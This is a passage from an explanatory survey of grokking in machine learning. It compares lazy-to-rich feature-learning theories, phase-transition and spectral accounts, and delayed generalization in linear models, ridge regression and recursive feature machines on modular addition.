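$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2-(\cos A-\cos B)^2-(\sin A+\sin B)^2+(\sin A-\sin B)^2 = 4\cos(A+B).$$

The other four give $4\sin(A+B)$ in the same way, and the output layer combines the two into the Clock's score. For every wrong answer, the scores over all frequencies sum to zero. No weight needs to be larger than 1, whatever the modulus.

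The upper bounds therefore rely on this construction from waves. Another compact solution with small weights would also work, but the lookup table of Morwani and colleagues would not. It uses two neurons per pair, so it needs about $2p^2$ neurons, and its weights grow with p. For that network, the same bound would require about $p^6$ triples, but only $p^3$ exist.

The premise is only that waves can be used to compute modular addition. The proof does not assume that any trained network uses them, so it would hold even if Nanda and colleagues had misread their transformer. Mohamadi and colleagues credit the circuit as part of their inspiration, but the step relies on trigonometry. Their dispute with Gromov over which weights training finds doesn't affect the proof either, because the theorem covers every network that fits the data with nearly the smallest possible weights.

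Whether gradient descent reaches such a network is an empirical question. The theory requires that the largest weight not grow with the modulus, and it did not when training included a slight penalty on that weight. Without the penalty, a few weights did grow, but Mohamadi and colleagues consider this growth unimportant.

### When the kernel changes

They also tracked the neural tangent kernel during training. In two-layer networks and in a one-layer transformer, it changed very little until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed a great deal. They trained the transformer with plain gradient descent, so Singh and colleagues' objection about output scaling under AdamW does not apply. In the two-layer network, smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy but made the network take longer to generalize.

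These measurements support a lazy start and place the change at the end of fitting, before the later jump in held-out accuracy. Features could therefore develop throughout the delay, as they did in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. But the measure was the size of the kernel's difference from its initial value, which also increases when the weights simply get larger. Under cross-entropy, weights tend to grow after a network has fitted its data, so part of the change may not be feature learning.

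### Grokking as a phase transition

Rubin and colleagues had already applied the idea of feature learning to Gromov's network in October 2023, using the physics of phase transitions. They add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay, train the network until the statistics of the weights settle, and calculate how likely each set of weights is. Their theory doesn't include training time, so they examine how the result changes with the noise, the width or the amount of data.

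The weights of each neuron separate into frequencies. Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency, taken as equal in the weights for a and b. The negative logarithm of its probability is, up to a constant,

$$p\left(\Phi - u\,m^2\,\Phi^2 + \frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3\right),$$

so low values are likely. The first term is ordinary weight decay, which favours Φ = 0. The second rewards the neuron for reducing the error, where m is the share of the target that the network has not yet learned, and u grows as the noise falls. The last is an extra penalty with strength γ that stops Φ from growing without limit.

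For small Φ the first term is larger than the second, so a weak wave tends to die out. A strong wave can sustain itself, which creates a second minimum well away from zero. As the noise falls, this minimum deepens until it is as deep as the one at zero, and neurons start to jump to it. This is a first-order transition, like water vapour condensing. Only some neurons jump at first because each neuron that acquires a wave reduces m, which weakens the reward for the rest, much as the first droplets lower the pressure of the remaining vapour.

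For addition modulo 401 with 1,000 neurons, Rubin and colleagues calculated that waves should appear in some neurons when the noise variance falls to about 0.227, and in almost all neurons below 0.175. As the variance falls between these two values, the unlearned share of the target drops from 1 to about 0.7.

These are numerical solutions of the theory, not measurements on trained networks. The paper's experiments used a different task, a linear function of 150 variables with a cubic correction. In ensembles of 200 networks, the transition became sharper as the researchers scaled up the problem. The networks learned the cubic part from about 3,000 examples, while a lazy network would have needed about 500,000.

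The theory is an incomplete explanation of delayed generalization. It uses the whole addition table, so there are no held-out pairs, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes the generalization gap. It does explain why features can appear abruptly when a setting changes gradually, but applying this to a single training run also requires assuming that time acts like falling noise or growing data. The extra penalty is also unusual. Rubin and colleagues chose it because it keeps the frequencies separate, although a more natural penalty gave similar results in an approximate calculation.

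### The error that weight decay leaves

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, from September 2026, does describe how learning changes over time. It proposes that feature learning continues after a network has fitted its data because weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small remaining error keeps changing the features.

The theory assumes squared loss and a homogeneous network, the kind in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, whose output scales as the D-th power of its weights. While the kernel is fixed, each of its eigenvectors is a separate direction in which the output can change, and its eigenvalue κ measures how easily. Training with weight decay λ then leaves a fixed share of the target unlearned in each direction:

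$$\frac{D\lambda}{\kappa + D\lambda}.$$

With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the relative error is about 2 percent if κ = 1 but 50 percent if κ = 0.02. The relative error is therefore largest in the directions that the initial features express poorly. This holds for any dataset and target.

The next step follows a single direction. Let y > 0 be the target's size in that direction and r the output minus the target. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, where D = 2, the paper derives

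$$\frac{dr}{dt} \approx -(\kappa+2\lambda)\,r - 2\lambda y, \qquad \frac{d\kappa}{dt} \approx -g\,r - 2\lambda\kappa.$$

In the first equation, the kernel pulls the error towards zero while weight decay pulls the output towards zero. The output ends up slightly too small, so r is negative. In the second equation, a negative r makes κ grow, at a rate set by the coupling g, while weight decay shrinks it. If the error adjusts much faster than the kernel, we can set the first equation to zero and substitute the result into the second:

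$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} \approx 2\lambda\left(\frac{gy}{\kappa+2\lambda}-\kappa\right).$$

The factor of λ in front makes this growth slow. With learning rate η, the delay in training steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay should leave it unchanged. Stronger decay speeds up the growth but lowers the level at which κ stops. If decay is too strong, κ never gets high enough for generalization, and if it is stronger still, the network cannot fit its training data.

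The two equations need much stronger assumptions than the formula for the remaining error. The chosen direction must stay close to an eigenvector of the kernel, most of the error must lie along it, and g must be positive and roughly constant. A positive g means that correcting an error also strengthens the features that correct it. Neither homogeneity nor the symmetry of the task implies this, and the paper assumes it because it fits the researchers' observations. The value of κ at which the network generalizes is also an input to the theory. The equations can therefore explain how fast features are learned, but not why the features that grow are useful on held-out pairs.

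### Thousands of small networks

The researchers tested the predictions on addition modulo 23. They trained a two-layer network for 24,000 steps at each of the 7,560 points on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates η and weight decays λ. With weak decay or a low learning rate, the networks memorized. They grokked in a band next to that region, and with stronger decay they failed to fit the data or lost an earlier fit. In the runs that grokked, the time for held-out accuracy to first reach 10 percent was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

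A 42 × 45 grid of one-block transformers, each trained for 60,000 steps, showed broadly the same pattern. The step at which held-out accuracy reached 80 percent also followed the same scaling. The derivation assumes homogeneity, which these transformers lack, so it does not strictly apply to them. The agreement suggests that the scaling does not depend on that assumption.

The scaling is weak evidence for feature learning, though. The paper points out that linear models, whose features never change, show the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay. The fit to the boundary between memorizing and grokking supports the predicted effect of the training settings, but not the predicted growth in features. In the fitted curve, κ grows by only about 0.03 percent between the end of fitting and generalization, and the researchers had to multiply the predicted times by about 25. They treat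 these values as effective parameters, not as measurements of the kernel.

Two other experiments examine the features directly. In a network learning addition modulo 97, the researchers averaged the kernel over examples with the same answer and normalized it to remove the effect of larger weights. Periodic patterns in this kernel kept getting stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was flat for much of that time.

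The other experiment used 40 pairs of networks, with identical starting weights and training data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained teacher. These networks reached 50 percent held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, long after the penalty had ended, compared with 20,200 for the others. This is the best evidence in the paper that early changes to the kernel affect when a network generalizes, but it doesn't test the equations for a single direction, because the penalty changed many directions at once.

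The predicted delay grows without bound as weight decay approaches zero, so the theory does not explain the runs by Gromov and by Kumar and colleagues that grokked without weight decay.

### Symmetry as the source of the waves

All three theories use waves, but only for part of the argument.

| Theory | Part that does not need waves | Part that uses waves |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Kernel methods fail; fitting with small enough weights leads to generalization | A small-weight solution for addition exists |
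| Rubin and colleagues | General equations for the weights at equilibrium | A separate calculation for each frequency |
| *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* | Weight decay leaves an error, and the error changes the kernel | The choice of a direction to follow |

Rubin and colleagues derive their waves from symmetry. The full addition table is symmetric under shifts of a and b, and any kernel with the same symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. When p is prime, multiplying a, b and the answer by the same nonzero number also preserves the table. This multiplication turns each frequency into another, so all the frequencies that the target needs must have equal eigenvalues. Rubin and colleagues then check the result against Gromov's existing cosine weights, which they had not assumed in the derivation, and find that the two agree.

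*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* likewise obtains its waves by writing the addition table as a sum of products of waves in a and b. But the symmetry is exact only for a suitable training set. A random selection of pairs breaks it, and symmetry alone then cannot guarantee that waves remain the right directions. Rubin and colleagues avoid this problem by using the whole table. Both grids modulo 23 used training pairs chosen by the difference a − b, so the set stayed the same when both numbers shifted together. The run modulo 97 used a random selection, but the kernel's leading eigenvectors still came to resemble waves. Learning that required looking inside a trained network, though not necessarily the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

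*Probability-Signature Dynamics* criticizes an earlier analysis for assuming that the Fourier basis is relevant to modular addition. The symmetry argument largely answers that criticism for the theories discussed here. The paper's other point, that training need not produce waves just because waves can represent addition, is harder to answer. The spectral theory handles this step by assuming that g is positive.

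Lin's *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) relies more clearly on a known solution, since it compares the leading directions of a trained network's kernel with Fourier features. Lin could make this comparison for Gromov's network, one of those tested, because its exact solution was already known.

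## Delayed generalization in linear models and kernel machines

The lazy-to-rich theories attribute late generalization to a change in a network's features. A linear model's features are fixed, yet it can also generalize long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) worked out how this happens in a very simple linear model.

### Two errors that fall at different speeds

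In their set-up, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Both compute a weighted sum of the same inputs, which are independent random numbers with variance 1. A finite training set varies more in some directions than in others. Let $\nu_i$ be the average squared input in direction i of the training set, and $d_i$ the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights in that direction. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so, up to a constant factor,

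$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i \nu_i d_i^2, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \sum_i d_i^2.$$

Gradient descent with learning rate η follows the training loss, and without weight decay it shrinks each difference separately:

$$d_i(t) = d_i(0)\,e^{-2\eta\nu_i t}.$$

If $\nu_i$ is small, the student learns direction i slowly, and the direction contributes little to the training loss but fully to the test loss. Suppose two directions have $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\nu_2 = 0.01$, and both differences start at 1. At ηt = 2, the training loss has fallen by 99 percent and the test loss by 54 percent.

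Nothing in these equations jumps. The jump appears when an experimenter converts the loss into accuracy by counting an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the test loss, which gives these accuracies:

| Test loss | 100ε | 4ε | ε | ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 38% | 68% | 95% |

Test accuracy therefore stays low through most of the test loss's long, steady decline and rises only near the end, when the loss crosses a threshold. The training loss crosses the same threshold earlier, and the delay is the time between the two crossings. Levi and colleagues conclude that neither the delay nor the jump in accuracy marks a change from memorization to understanding.

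The length of the delay depends mainly on r, the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. When r is below 1, random matrix theory puts the smallest $\nu_i$ at about $(1-\sqrt r)^2$. Late in training, the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt r)^2$, and both shrink at a rate of about $4\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2$. Dividing the logarithm of the factor by the rate gives

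$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-\sqrt r)\right)}{2\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2}.$$

With η = 0.01 and a strict threshold, the delay is about 700 steps for r = 0.5 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9. When r is above 1, the training data contain no information about some directions. Without weight decay, the student never learns them, and the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/r of its initial value.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a similar delay in logistic regression, a linear method for classification, that occurs even without regularization. The delay is longest when the training data are close to the point where a flat boundary can just separate the two classes.

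The threshold explanation does not apply directly to modular addition, where the model's output counts as correct if the right answer has the highest logit. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the held-out loss also stayed high for thousands of epochs and then fell suddenly, so measuring accuracy cannot have created the delay.

### Gaussian processes

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, looked for delayed generalization in Gaussian processes, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. In their experiments, training adjusted how quickly this similarity faded with distance and how strong it was overall, balancing the fit to the data against a penalty for complexity. On two classification tasks, one of them sparse parity with three relevant inputs and 37 irrelevant ones, validation accuracy rose well after training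 accuracy.

They also produced a delay in linear regression, but only under contrived conditions. They trained the model on two points with three misleading extra inputs, and its initial weight on the useful input was 0.0005, compared with 0.9 on each of the others.

Miller and colleagues propose that a model groks when complicated solutions that fit the data are easy to reach and simple ones are not. A penalty on complexity then slowly moves the model from a complicated solution to a simple one. In support of this, the delayed rise disappeared from their linear and Gaussian-process classification experiments when they removed the penalty. The proposal assumes that simpler solutions generalize better, but whether they do depends on the task, as it does for solutions with small weights. The proposal also cannot be the only explanation, since the linear student above groks without a penalty.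 These Gaussian processes are also not strictly fixed-feature models, because training changes their measure of similarity.

### A proof for ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) can fit its training data early, predict badly on new data for an arbitrarily long time afterwards, and eventually generalize. They point out that earlier grokking proofs left out at least one of these steps. Mohamadi and colleagues, for example, did not prove that gradient descent reaches the small-weight solution that generalizes.

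The argument is easiest to follow when the correct output is always zero. Suppose the model has m weights and n training examples, with m much larger than n. The training examples span at most n directions in the space of weights. Let $\theta_\perp$ be the part of the weights outside those directions. It has no effect on any training prediction, so the loss gradient never changes it, and each step of gradient descent with weight decay λ only multiplies it by a constant:

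$$\theta_\perp \rightarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_\perp.$$

In one of their experiments, n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. The part of the weights that affects the training predictions takes at most about 150 steps to halve, while $\theta_\perp$ takes about 6,900. With the same settings but a nonzero target, their bound implies that the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles this bound. With no weight decay, $\theta_\perp$ keeps its random initial value and the model never generalizes.

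The full theorem covers any target that is a weighted sum of the model's features, given enough examples. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a similarly complete proof is possible for a network that moves from lazy to rich training.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved a closely related model exactly, including momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Some directions in the space of weights affect the training predictions, some affect only predictions on new inputs, and some affect neither. Late generalization depends on the directions that affect only new inputs. If the weights' component in those directions starts at size $g_0$, the time it takes to shrink to size ε is approximately

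$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{g_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where β is the strength of the momentum. Without momentum, the delay is again proportional to 1/(ηλ).

Kim tested this account in a synthetic model with 60 weights by enlarging or shrinking only that component after the model had fitted its data. This didn't change the training predictions, but it shifted the time at which the component became small by the predicted amount. Enlarging the component tenfold added about 1,100 steps.

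### Why the scaling is not evidence of feature learning

Several theories of grokking in neural networks, including those in *Omnigrok* and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, also predict a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). Each step of weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, so any process limited by the speed of weight decay takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), whether the decay is removing leftover random weights or helping new features to grow.

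Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17 under 27 combinations of learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum β. Among the runs that generalized, the time to reach 90 percent held-out accuracy was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), as in the linear model. But the network did not behave like a linear model. At step 2,000, after the network had fitted its training data, Kim recorded which directions in weight space affected only the held-out predictions. The weights' component in those directions then shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim attributes this to feature learning, which had changed the relevant directions. All the runs started from the same weights and used the same training pairs, so other networks might differ in the details, but one example is enough to show that the scaling does not rule out either explanation.

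A better test of whether the features change is to refit the output layer, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did. If the features are fixed, refitting gives the same layer, and so the same held-out accuracy, at every point in training. In ridge regression, refitting would skip the delay. In their network for addition modulo 31, the refitted layer's held-out accuracy rose to 90 percent during training, so the features must have changed.

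### Kernel machines that learn features

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found late generalization on modular arithmetic itself without using a neural network. Their recursive feature machine alternates between fitting a kernel method and changing the kernel. For addition modulo p, the input x joins the one-hot vectors for a and b into a list of 2p entries. One version of the machine measures the similarity of two inputs by

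$$K(x, x') = \left(x^\top M x'\right)^2,$$

where the matrix M starts as the identity. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Solve a system of linear equations to fit the training answers exactly.
2. At every training input, calculate the matrix $J$ of slopes of the p outputs with respect to the 2p input entries, and average over the n training inputs: $G = \frac1n\sum_\mu J_\mu J_\mu^\top$.
3. Replace M with the square root of G.

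The matrix G, the average gradient outer product, records which combinations of input entries affect the outputs. For instance, if a model's only output is $x_1 + x_2$, its slopes are always (1, 1) and every entry of G is 1. The next kernel then compares two inputs only by their sums. The slopes are derivatives with respect to the inputs, and the machine does not adjust any weights by gradient descent or backpropagation.

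Modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed for about eight iterations. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100 percent. Training loss was zero at every iteration, so it could not have been used to predict the rise. The loss on the correct answer's output alone was just as flat as the overall test loss, so averaging over the 61 outputs had not hidden steady progress.

M had been changing all along. Its lower-left block, which links the possible values of b to those of a, gradually became circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place:

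$$\begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_1 & c_2\\ c_2 & c_0 & c_1\\ c_1 & c_2 & c_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Mallinar and colleagues measured circulant deviation, which is how much the entries vary along each wrapped diagonal relative to the size of the block. It fell almost linearly from the first iteration. For multiplication and division, the circulant pattern appeared after they reordered the numbers by their exponents.

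A short calculation suggests why a circulant block helps with addition. Each entry depends only on the difference between its column and its row, so we can write it as g(column − row). For two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) that share no number in the same position, the block contributes

$$g(a-b') + g(a'-b)$$

to the similarity before squaring. The two differences are equal modulo p exactly when a + b and a′ + b′ are. Modulo 7, comparing (5, 4) with (6, 3) gives g(2) + g(2), while comparing (5, 4) with (0, 0) gives g(5) + g(3). If the values of g are random with mean zero, the square is on average twice as large for pairs with the same sum. The original kernel, with M equal to the identity, gives both comparisons a similarity of zero.

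Applying a circulant matrix to a wave gives a wave of the same frequency, possibly with a different amplitude and phase, so a Fourier transform splits the matrix into separate frequencies. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks carries out the Fourier multiplication algorithm exactly, using every frequency. The proof requires the full table of pairs and a different matrix for each answer, whereas the actual machine learns one matrix from part of the table. The proof therefore shows that circulant features can support the algorithm, but not that the trained machine uses it.

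Their interventions give stronger evidence that the features cause generalization. An ordinary kernel machine generalized when they transformed its inputs with a random circulant block, and it did better than the machine that learned its own transformation. A random block has no preferred frequencies, so a small set of key frequencies is not necessary for generalization. With the same kind of transformation, a two-layer network trained on 17.5 percent of the pairs reached 100 percent test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while the network with ordinary one-hot inputs had not done so after 3,000.

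### Whether one explanation should cover every case

These models produce similar curves for different reasons.

| Model | What changes slowly | Do the features change? | Delayed generalization without a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear student with more examples than inputs | Weights in directions that are rare in the training data | No | Yes |
| Ridge regression with more weights than examples | Weights that the training data do not constrain | No | No, it never generalizes |
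| Gaussian process classification | The settings of the kernel and the fit | Only through those settings | Not observed |
| Recursive feature machine | The matrix M | Yes | Yes |

An explanation of one case may therefore not hold for another. The linear student shows that late generalization can occur without weight decay, but a particular transformer may still need weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) likewise recommends studying the mechanisms of the delay separately from the shape of the learning curve.

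A defender of the lazy-to-rich account can reply that the fixed-feature examples reveal little about modular addition. The linear student and ridge regression eventually succeed because their features already suit the target. But Mohamadi and colleagues proved that kernel methods need a constant fraction of the whole table to achieve a low squared error on modular addition with one-hot inputs. The ridge regression theorem does not avoid this problem, because the number of examples it requires grows with the fourth power of the length of the target's weight vector. With the features of the original quadratic kernel, that is on the order of $p^2$ examples, the size of the table.

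The recursive feature machine supports this reply. Its first iteration is an ordinary kernel method, which fits the training pairs and fails on the rest. The machine generalizes only after M has changed. The lower bound applies to methods that treat all the numbers alike. Random circulant features fall outside it because a circulant block encodes the numbers' cyclic order, so their success does not contradict the bound.

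Even so, part of the delay in a network may resemble the delay in a linear model. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's network, a refitted output layer could perform well with the features thousands of updates before the network's own output layer made full use of them.
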